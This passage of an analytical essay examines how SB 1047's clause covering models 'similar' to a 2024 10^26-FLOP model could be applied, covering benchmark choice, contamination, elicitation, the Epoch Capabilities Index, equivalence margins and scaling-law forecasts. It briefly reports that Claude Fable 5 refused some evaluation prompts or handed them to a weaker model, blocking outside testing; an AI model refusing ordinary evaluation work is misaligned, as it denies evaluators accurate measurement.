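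A regulator would probably prefer the typical developer. The wording slightly favours this reading, because the clause refers to "an" artificial intelligence model and to what one could reasonably expect, and a reasonable person expects an ordinary result from an unspecified developer. The bill's structure also supports it, because the plain compute test would have covered every model above 10^26, not only the excellent ones, so a model equal to an ordinary member of that group seems close enough to be covered too. But only a handful of companies could have afforded such a run in 2024, and "typical" means little among five or six companies with different methods.

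A developer would find its own method the easiest standard to apply. It has records of its smaller runs and can extend the trend to 10^26, with an error that depends on how well such fits predict scores. As a legal standard, though, this reading gives odd results. If the comparison uses the developer's current method, the clause covers almost nothing, because the same method with less compute normally gives a worse model. If it uses the developer's 2024 method, coverage depends on how much that developer has improved. A company that was excellent in 2024 and has improved little since could remain uncovered while a rival with a worse model is covered. A company founded in 2026 would have no 2024 method to compare against.

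The weakest-model reading fails if the reference model may be hypothetical. One could spend 10^26 operations training a model on random text, and it would learn nothing. Every model performs at least as well as that, so the clause would cover them all. The reading makes sense only if the reference is the weakest *real* model above the threshold. But then one company's failed run would lower the performance level at which everyone else's models are covered, as Mowshowitz pointed out with his Falcon example.

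A great advantage of using the first real model is that people can test it. But the clause would have had no effect until such a model appeared, and its standard would then have depended on which company trained one first. If that was xAI with Grok 3, the standard would correspond to 4.6 times the threshold. If it was OpenAI with GPT-4.5, the standard might correspond to anything from just over the threshold to nearly six times it, depending on what OpenAI's unpublished records show. The text gives this reading little support, since it never mentions a first model.

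The best fit, then, is a model trained competently with just over 10^26 FLOP. "Competently" could mean to the standard of the leading laboratory or to that of its nearest rivals, and in the example above the choice changes the bar by a factor of two.

### What "in 2024" fixes

The phrase may fix the model's training date, its training methods, or both. The date limits the methods, because a developer training in 2024 could use only what was available then, but a developer could still train a model in 2026 with the data and techniques of 2024.

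The phrase "operations in 2024", read strictly as a date, is hard to apply to real models. OpenAI probably finished the main training of GPT-4.5 in 2024 but released the model in 2025. Grok 3's training spanned the new year. Even with 200,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 67 days, so for a release in February 2025 xAI almost certainly began in 2024. The wording permits counting only the operations performed before 1 January 2025, but that would be a silly basis for a safety law.

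The methods reading suits the clause better. If the phrase was meant to hold the standard of performance at the 2024 level, it does not matter when the model was trained, but it matters a great deal which 2024 methods count.

Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much better use of post-training, which led to the first reasoning models. Until then, Epoch AI estimates, most language models had used about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. The new techniques made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. This figure is rough, based on limited data, and varies by benchmark, but it means that a later developer who has these techniques would need about a tenth as much compute to match a reference model from early 2024 as to match one from December 2024 that also used them. Ordinary progress over the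 year changes the compute needed by a factor of only about two and a half.

It is also doubtful that anyone in 2024 could have built the December version, which combines the year's largest training run with the year's best post-training. Epoch AI argues that the techniques were probably not mature enough to apply at GPT-4.5's scale, and that trying would have taken more time and experimental compute than OpenAI could spare. The best-laboratory reading of "could have built" should therefore exclude this model, although a looser reading that adds up all the methods known by 31 December would include it.

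If "in 2024" fixes the methods, a model trained later can still serve as evidence without being the reference model. The most direct evidence would come from a replica trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, using 2024 techniques and only data from before 2025. The cut-off matters because newer web pages contain benchmark answers and text written by stronger models. The training run alone would cost about $70 million at the prices Jack Clark estimated in 2024, and less today.

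Using existing models to set limits on the reference model's performance takes fewer resources. A competent 2025 or 2026 model trained with a little over 10^26 FLOP should be at least as good as the reference model, because its developer had better methods. A new model that matches this existing model very probably meets the standard, while one that falls short may or may not. The reference model should also outperform a good 2024 model trained with less compute, such as Llama 3.1, so a new model that is clearly worse than Llama 3.1 is probably not covered. Neither limit is strict, since models trained with equal compute can differ widely.

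The Claude models that Kaplan described cannot set the upper limit because they are below the threshold. But those that advanced the frontier in 2026 would almost certainly exceed the reference model under any of the five readings, except perhaps the developer's own method. Which model is the reference hardly matters for models that strong, but it does matter for the many models between Llama 3.1 and the first confirmed runs above 10^26.

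## Which benchmarks should decide whether two models perform alike?

SB 1047's equivalence clause relied on benchmarks "commonly used" to measure general performance. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition in which a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark as a shared framework for comparing models, so common use is nearly part of the definition. General performance is harder to measure because each benchmark covers only certain tasks, so someone has to pick several and combine the results. The popular benchmarks also change quickly.

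### What developers reported in 2024 and in 2026

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 14 older tests for which Epoch relies on developers' own published scores. They include MMLU, GSM8K (school-level maths problems), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning). In early 2024, these were the obvious candidates for "commonly used" benchmarks.

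Some benchmarks were already saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the remaining differences meant little. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K in March 2023, and two much cheaper models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, scored 91 percent.

None of the 14 benchmarks appears in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The announcement reports about 40 results, many of them on tests of agents that operate a computer, write software or look for security flaws. The table below shows how far apart the models OpenAI listed scored on five of the announcement's benchmarks.

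| Benchmark | Existed in May 2024? | Lowest and highest score | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 97.5–98.5% | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 92.6–96.0% | 3.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | No | 57.2–65.0% | 7.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | No | 73.2–97.6% | 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | No | 19.1–57.9% | 38.8 |

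The two benchmarks that existed when the California Senate voted on the clause are nearly useless for telling these models apart. Later ones are becoming less useful too, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems released in August 2024. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) was reporting scores on it of 95.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI left the benchmark out of its September table.

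A benchmark may change between versions while keeping its name. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If a statute named "Terminal-Bench" without a version, the same model's score could differ by about 40 points depending on which version was used.

Newer benchmarks do not solve the problem, because those hard enough to test 2026 models are often too hard for a 2024 reference model. On the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers, GPT-4o scored 0 percent and Grok 3 scored 4 percent, so the test barely distinguishes a typical 2024 model from one trained with several times the threshold compute.

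Useful benchmarks are moderately difficult for models near the reference model. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 405B scored 10 percent, GPT-4.5 scored 38 percent and Grok 3 scored 56 percent. These scores are well spread across the range where the reference model probably falls. But OTIS Mock AIME came out in December 2024, so it could hardly count as commonly used that year.

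*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between sensitivity and range. If all the questions are about equally hard, a benchmark is very sensitive to differences near that level but can't detect them elsewhere. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level. A benchmark built for an equivalence clause should be narrow, with many questions set near the reference model's ability. Benchmark makers have little reason to build one, since most of their users want to compare the newest models.

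### When each model wins on one test

In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 97.6 percent to 87.8, but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam by 57.2 percent to 65.0. If Claude Fable 5.1 were the reference model, whether a regulator judged GPT-6 Astra's performance "similar or greater" could depend on which benchmark the regulator used.

A fails if it has to match B on every benchmark and passes if it only has to match B on one, but B would also pass that test with A as the reference. Averaging the scores puts A slightly ahead, at 77.4 to B's 76.4. If the regulator thinks broad knowledge matters more than mathematics and counts Humanity's Last Exam twice, B leads by 72.6 to 70.7.

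Some of this variation is systematic. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predicted each model's score on each benchmark from its overall ability, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Claude models would therefore look closer to any given standard on a list of benchmarks weighted towards programming than on one weighted towards images.

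The choice of test also affects how fast models seem to be improving, and so how soon ordinary models would catch up with a fixed 2024 standard. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It used WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained models hardest, so the speed-up may not extend to other tasks.

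### Leaked questions, test settings and chance

Scores can mislead even when everyone agrees on the benchmark. One reason is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. OpenAI then built a version from vulnerabilities of the preceding three months, and Astra's score fell to 39.0 percent and Sol's to 5.5 percent.

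The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole fall. Either way, the new test changes the comparison, because the weaker model goes from more than three-quarters of the stronger one's score, which someone might call similar, to a seventh.

Across many benchmarks, developers' attention to a benchmark seems to raise models' scores only slightly on average. Ho and colleagues split recent benchmarks into those on which a leading developer had reported results and those on which none had, then estimated every model's ability from each group. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were higher by the equivalent of two or three months of progress at the frontier, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An individual developer could still have trained heavily on a particular test.

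An equivalence clause also gives developers a reason to want low scores, since a model that falls short of the reference escapes the law's duties. The easiest way to get a low score is to limit elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that a tester gives the model. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36 percent on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning and 78 percent with a generous reasoning allowance. GPT-4.5, a plausible stand-in for the reference model, scored 38 percent, so Sonnet 4.5 either roughly matches it or doubles its score, depending on the reasoning setting.

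Epoch AI takes a model's best score across settings, and OpenAI reports the highest score at any level of effort. A legal test would need the same rule, or developers could choose settings that lower their model's score. It would also need a rule for which prompts and tools the reference model gets, because those available in 2026 are better than those available in 2024, and using them raises the score that other models are compared against.

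Safeguards can also prevent outsiders from measuring a model's performance accurately. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, this fallback happened every time, so the score would measure Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

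Benchmark scores also vary by chance, because a benchmark is a sample of possible questions and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The software company Vellum, relaying Anthropic's results on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If two models each have a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and a 95 percent range of about 11 points either way. The scores of Claude Fable 5 (24.7 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (29.0 percent) are therefore indistinguishable, while that of Fable 5.1 (52.6 percent) is clearly higher than both. OpenAI's table gives Fable 5 a score of 21.4 on the same benchmark, and these figures don't show whether the 3.3-point discrepancy comes from different settings or from chance.

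Repeating a benchmark averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on some benchmarks, and in one such case still reports a score of 0.55 ± 0.03. Comparing two models question by question works better, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so affects the difference less.

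### How an index combines many benchmarks

A composite index estimates one capability score from many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That approach draws on the statistics used in school examinations to place pupils who took different tests on one scale.

The index gives each model one number, its ability. Each benchmark gets two. Its difficulty is the ability at which a model should score 50 percent, and its slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them in a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

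expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 above that difficulty. Multiplying this gap by WeirdML's slope gives 0.368, so the model's expected score on WeirdML is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)), or 59 percent. On ARC-AGI, the product is 0.966 and the expected score is 72 percent. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and about 25 percent on ARC-AGI.

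The calculation can also be run backwards to estimate a model's ability from a single score. A score of 59 percent on WeirdML implies an ability of about 150, and so does a score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Two models with these scores would be rated equal even if they were never given the same test. This is the main attraction for an equivalence clause, because a 2024 model tested on the old benchmarks could be compared with a 2026 model tested on the new ones.

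The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so the researchers have a computer find the values that together best reproduce the collected scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The benchmarks must have enough models in common for the fit to link them. The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and requires at least four benchmark scores per model.

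Scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. It also adjusts scores for lucky guesses and faulty questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43 percent of the problems in the easier tiers had errors.

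Differences in slope are another reason not to define "similar" as a margin in percentage points. Near a score of 50 percent, one index point corresponds to about two percentage points on WeirdML and about five on ARC-AGI. A margin of five percentage points would therefore allow a gap in ability of about 2.5 index points on WeirdML but only about 1 on ARC-AGI.

The formula also gives more weight than a plain average to gains near the top of the curve, which changes the comparison between models A and B. If the two benchmarks had equal slopes, A's 9.8-point lead on FrontierMath Tier 4 would represent about five times as much ability as B's 7.8-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam. The average put the two models almost level, but this calculation puts A well ahead, largely because of a few problems near the ceiling.

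### How precise the index is

Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent range for each model except the two that fix the scale. These are the figures, as of September 2026, for some models close to where the reference model might be.

| Model | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| Grok 3 | 139.1 | 136.4–140.3 |

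The range for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, is about 5 points wide. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so the range covers a little over four months of progress. The best score among models without extended reasoning rose by 6 points a year, and at that pace 5 points take ten months. Some ranges are much wider. The range for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from December 2024, runs from 124.3 to 136.9, which includes most of the distance between Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.5.

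This is precise enough to say that GPT-4.5 is better than Llama 3.1 405B, but not to rank o1-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 with confidence.

The published ranges also leave out some sources of doubt, including the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, their estimate of the frontier's yearly gain stayed within about a fifth of the original figure, so the broad trend doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. A single model's score is more sensitive to that choice. Their framework uses whole-benchmark scores, so splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would double its weight, and they acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that performs like a 160 on mathematics but has a general score of 155. A regulator could move such a model's general score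 by several points by including more or less mathematics.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. GPT-4.5 scored 136.5 in an earlier version with 39 benchmarks and now scores 137.6. A model could therefore cross a legal cutoff without anyone retraining or retesting it. A law that used the index would have to name a dated version.

It is also unclear whether equal gaps on the index are equal differences in ability, because this depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating ability to benchmark scores. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On a logistic curve, raising a score from 50 to 73 percent takes about as much extra ability as raising it from 88 to 95. If scores instead rose in a straight line from 0 to 100 percent, the first improvement would take more than three times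 as much extra ability as the second. Ho and colleagues found that such a line fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did.

The order of models depends much less on that assumption than the distances between them do. Under a clause that covers "similar or greater" performance, the order is enough to decide whether a model's performance is greater, and an index ranks models quite well when the gap is large. But deciding whether performance is similar requires a distance, and the data do not settle how to measure it.

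### How close counts as "similar"

A test may find no statistically significant difference between two models because they perform alike or because it has too few questions to detect a difference. With 20 questions, almost any two models would show no significant difference. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to conclude from this result alone that the models are equivalent.

To show that two models are equivalent, evaluators first set a margin, the largest difference that still counts as similar. They then calculate the range of differences compatible with the data, and conclude that the models are equivalent only if the whole range lies inside the margin. If the standard is "similar or greater" performance, only the lower end of the range matters, because a model that is much better than the reference also meets the standard. Medical researchers use the same method to show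 that a cheaper drug is no worse than an established one.

Suppose we want to know whether o1-mini matches GPT-4.5, the reference model. The difference in their scores is −1.0. Assuming symmetrical and independent errors, the published ranges give a 90 percent range for the difference of roughly −4.4 to +2.4. This range includes zero, so there is no detectable difference. With a margin of 5 points, o1-mini counts as similar because the whole range is within that margin. With a margin of 3 points, the data neither establish similarity nor rule it out.

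Many comparisons would be inconclusive, and whether the law covered those models would depend on the wording of the rule. The clause didn't specify whether "no significant difference" was enough to count two models as similar or whether the state had to prove equivalence. Under the first standard, poor testing would bring more models under the law. Under the second, a developer could avoid the law by publishing as few scores as possible.

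The scale has no natural margin, but there are some limits on what would be reasonable. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models of 2026 at 8 points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Few people would call those two models similar, so 8 is probably too wide. At the other end, if the margin were 2 points and the errors were like those of o1-mini and GPT-4.5, a model would have to score about 1.4 points *above* the reference before anyone could confirm that it was no more than 2 points below.

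A margin of 5 points is easier to apply, but it could include a model trained with far less compute than the threshold. If the reference model scores about 134, halfway between Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the margin extends down to 129 and includes Llama 3.1 405B, which used well under half the threshold compute. This calculation also assumes that the reference model's score is known, but if nobody has trained that model, someone would first have to forecast its score.

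## How well can the scores of an untrained model be predicted?

Researchers usually forecast the score of an untrained model in two steps. First, they fit a curve relating training compute to pretraining loss and extend it to the planned amount of compute. Then they fit a second curve relating loss to benchmark scores and read off the score at the predicted loss. Some researchers instead fit scores directly to compute. Both methods assume that the developer will train the new model in much the same way as the older models used to fit the curves.

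### From compute to loss

A model's loss depends on how much probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. A loss of 1.88 means that this probability is typically about e^(−1.88), or 15 percent, and a loss of 1.80 means it is typically about 17 percent. Some developers call the loss log-perplexity.

The best-known formula for predicting loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

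L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict every word a writer will choose. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. A computer searches for the values of E, A, B, α and β that best reproduce the measured losses.

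In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the fit. They recovered data on 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in a published chart, fitted the same formula to them and got different constants.

| Constant | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
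| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their training runs when they should have added them up, and the smaller numbers made the software stop the original search before it had found the best values. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The mistake also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

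### The predicted loss at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The formula needs both N and D, while a compute threshold fixes only their product. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their own large model, Chinchilla, on 20 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit implies that about this ratio makes the best use of compute. With D = 20N, the rule that training compute is about 6 × N × D becomes 120 × N², so:

- at 10^25 FLOP, N = √(10^25 / 120) = 2.89 × 10^11 parameters and D = 5.77 × 10^12 tokens
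- at 10^26 FLOP, N = √(10^26 / 120) = 9.13 × 10^11 parameters and D = 1.83 × 10^13 tokens

The loss is then E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

| Fit and compute | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 10^25 | 1.6934 | 406.4 / 7,716 = 0.0527 | 410.7 / 4,322 = 0.0950 | 1.841 |
| Published, 10^26 | 1.6934 | 406.4 / 11,402 = 0.0356 | 410.7 / 6,000 = 0.0684 | 1.797 |
| Corrected, 10^25 | 1.8172 | 482.01 / 9,681 = 0.0498 | 2085.43 / 46,573 = 0.0448 | 1.912 |
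| Corrected, 10^26 | 1.8172 | 482.01 / 14,449 = 0.0334 | 2085.43 / 70,963 = 0.0294 | 1.880 |

Ten times as much compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.044 under the published fit and by 0.032 under the corrected one. At 10^26 FLOP, the two fits' predictions differ by about 0.08, roughly twice the effect of that tenfold increase. Under the published fit, a developer could reach a loss of 1.880 with about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the corrected fit, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.797, because that is below E.

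Even rounding matters when extrapolating this far. The body of the 2022 paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP by about 0.011, a quarter of the reduction the published fit predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. The ratio of tokens to parameters matters less. The published fit implies a best ratio of about 70, but using 70 instead of 20 changes the predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP by only 0.003.

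The errors are this large partly because the threshold is so far from the data. The largest combination in the experiments, 16 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and 10^26 is about 2,000 times that. Besiroglu and colleagues also give a standard error of 0.03 for E, about as large as the predicted gain from ten times the compute. Errors in the constants largely offset each other within the range of the data, so the curve still passes close to the points, but they need not cancel far outside that range.

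Better software doesn't remove this problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier research and searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those the standard method found. It then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of that range came from the standard method's failure to find the best fit. But on a synthetic data set, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. These are the extremes of what the data allow, and most acceptable curves would lie closer together. But a developer who reports only one curve doesn't show a regulator how wide the range is.

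Predictions also depend on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Hoffmann formula with a newer one on several sets of training runs. On one full set, the two had similar errors at the largest scales, but on an L-shaped selection from that set, the Hoffmann formula's error at those scales was about six times the newer one's. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling fits, found that differences in formula, training set-up, evaluation and fitting method can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

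The 2022 work's practical advice to increase parameters and tokens together has held up best, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it. Developers need the ratio of parameters to tokens to decide how to divide a compute budget, but applying an equivalence clause requires knowing the level of performance, which the same experiments determine much less precisely.

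### From loss to a benchmark score

Loss falls smoothly, but scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. Suppose that on some invented benchmark the relation is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(50 × (loss − 1.880)))

The corrected prediction of loss for 10^26 FLOP is 1.880, and a model with that loss scores 50 percent. For 10^25 FLOP, the corrected prediction is 1.912, and a model with that loss scores 17 percent. This rise from ten times the compute is plausible for a benchmark suited to models near the threshold.

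If the forecast loss of 1.880 is wrong by 0.01, or about half of one percent, the reference model's score is wrong by 12 percentage points. It would score 62 percent if the true loss is 1.870 and 38 percent if it is 1.890. The published fit predicts a loss of 1.797, which would give a score of 98 percent instead of 50, even though the two fits use largely the same experiments.

The same error of 0.01 changes the score less where the curve is flat. A model expected to score 95 percent would score between 92 and 97 percent. Forecasts therefore look most accurate on nearly saturated benchmarks, where scores hardly distinguish one model from another, as the previous section explained.

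The flat part at the bottom causes a different problem, because researchers must first locate the steep part. On this benchmark, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores about 0.25%, which is about one right answer if the benchmark has 500 questions. Under the corrected fit, reaching that loss takes 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a large training run by academic standards. Smaller models do no better, so someone who can test only models of this size and below has almost no information about where the steep part begins.

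### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Converting a model's probabilities into benchmark scores adds further noise. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this conversion on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of small open models. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result tracked its training compute.

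The probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A multiple-choice test, however, compares the correct answer only with the few wrong ones listed. When the probability was calculated over just the listed answers, it tracked compute as closely for only about 40 percent of the questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relation further.

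For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent, so the benchmark marks it right. A larger model might give the correct answer 4 percent and the same wrong answer 5 percent. Its loss is lower because it gives the correct answer twice the probability, but the benchmark marks it wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how the probability of each wrong answer changes as models grow, which the loss formula does not cover.

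Averaging over many questions cancels much of this noise, so a forecast of a whole benchmark is more reliable than one of a single question. Schaeffer and colleagues studied multiple-choice tests, and their explanation doesn't carry over directly to newer benchmarks on which a model writes software or operates a computer. Scores on those benchmarks can jump suddenly for a different reason, which is that one wrong step out of twenty may make the model fail the whole task.

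### Forecasts within one developer's models

The best-known successes are developers' forecasts of their own models. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, it predicted the model's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extended the curve to GPT-4 (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). The average score followed the curve, although on individual problems a larger model sometimes did worse than a smaller one.

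Meta used a two-step method for Llama 3. It first fitted a curve from compute to the probability of the correct answer, then an S-shaped curve from that probability to accuracy. The extrapolation covered about four orders of magnitude in compute, and the Llama 3 paper reports that it only slightly underestimated the largest model's score on ARC-Challenge.

These results are impressive, but the developers chose which benchmarks to forecast and which forecasts to publish. A more systematic test came in December 2025 from Krajewski and colleagues, mostly at Apple. They trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted scores to compute directly:

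−log(score) = A / C^α

Here C is the training compute, and A and α are separate constants for each benchmark. For example, if a model scores 40 percent, −log(0.40) is 0.916. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute divides this by 10^0.2, or 1.58, to give 0.578, which corresponds to a score of 56 percent. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjusted the scores for guessing.

They fitted the constants to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, at 5.6 points. On LBPP, a programming benchmark where scores were still low, the error was 1.5 points, but this was 13 percent of the score.

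A more flexible formula, whose curve has a bend, had an average error of 2.5 points. It did much better than the simple formula on some benchmarks and much worse on others. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, its error was 0.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the simple formula. On Winogrande, its error was 3.6 points, compared with 1.2. A developer could not have known in advance which formula to trust for a given benchmark, and one that wanted a low forecast could have picked whichever formula gave the lower score.

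Krajewski and colleagues also found that predicting scores directly worked better than predicting the loss first and then the score from it, because the errors of the two steps compound. Their results are good evidence that benchmark scores are predictable over short extrapolations under controlled conditions. The conditions were very favourable, though. One team trained every model, using the same architecture and data mixture, and tested the models before any post-training. The largest model used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the threshold is about 2,500 times higher. The twelve benchmarks were also old and fairly easy, and developers had stopped including half of them in their announcements by 2026.

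### Forecasts across developers

Anyone forecasting how another company's model would score has to account for differences in data, methods and post-training. The standard early study is David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), which covered eleven model architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. When Owen extrapolated to ten times more compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. An error of 18 points on a single task could easily be larger than the gap between two models being compared.

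In the same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, using published scores of existing models from many developers instead of training new ones. A few underlying abilities accounted for most of the variation between benchmarks, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. Measurements of these abilities predicted results on harder tasks fairly well. But learning how efficient a family is requires testing at least one of its models. The reference model in an equivalence clause belongs to no family, so its efficiency has to be assumed.

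The largest test since then is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, February 2026), which used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. Most of the evaluations were of open-weight models that had been post-trained in different ways. The researchers estimated the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should not exceed, rather than the average score, and found that an S-shaped curve described it well. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the curve gives 83 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and 54 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

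To test whether the curves stayed accurate, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the following three months. If a curve was still accurate, 2 percent of the new models would score above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. On the mathematics benchmark, more new models than expected scored above the curve, because developers kept getting better results from the same compute. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval.

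This supports the idea that compute limits what a developer can achieve, at least on tests of knowledge, but it is weaker support for forecasting a reference model's scores. The researchers deliberately checked the curves only within the range of compute they had already seen, so they tested extrapolation in time but not in compute. Three months is also a short time. And a flat line that ignored compute did better than one might expect. On average, the share of models at or below it was 3.6 percentage points off the target, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

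The choice of a near-top level also matters for the law. A near-top curve approximates the best result a skilled developer could get, which is one reading of the hypothetical model. If the hypothetical model is instead a typical developer's result, the relevant curve is lower, and the prediction must also account for the spread of models around it.

Zhang and colleagues found one pattern that favours testing models after post-training. Among models straight out of pretraining, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the best scores after post-training rose much more steadily with compute. Pretrained models were already close to the top scores on knowledge benchmarks but far below them on mathematics and instruction following. A forecast based on pretrained models' scores would therefore be about right for knowledge but far too low for mathematics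 and instruction following.

### Which forecast an equivalence clause requires

SB 1047's equivalence clause would have required predicting the scores of both the developer's own model and the reference model. Developers can predict their own model's scores from others in the same family, and such forecasts have a good record. Predicting the reference model's scores means forecasting across developers, unless the clause is read to mean that the reference model uses the developer's own method.

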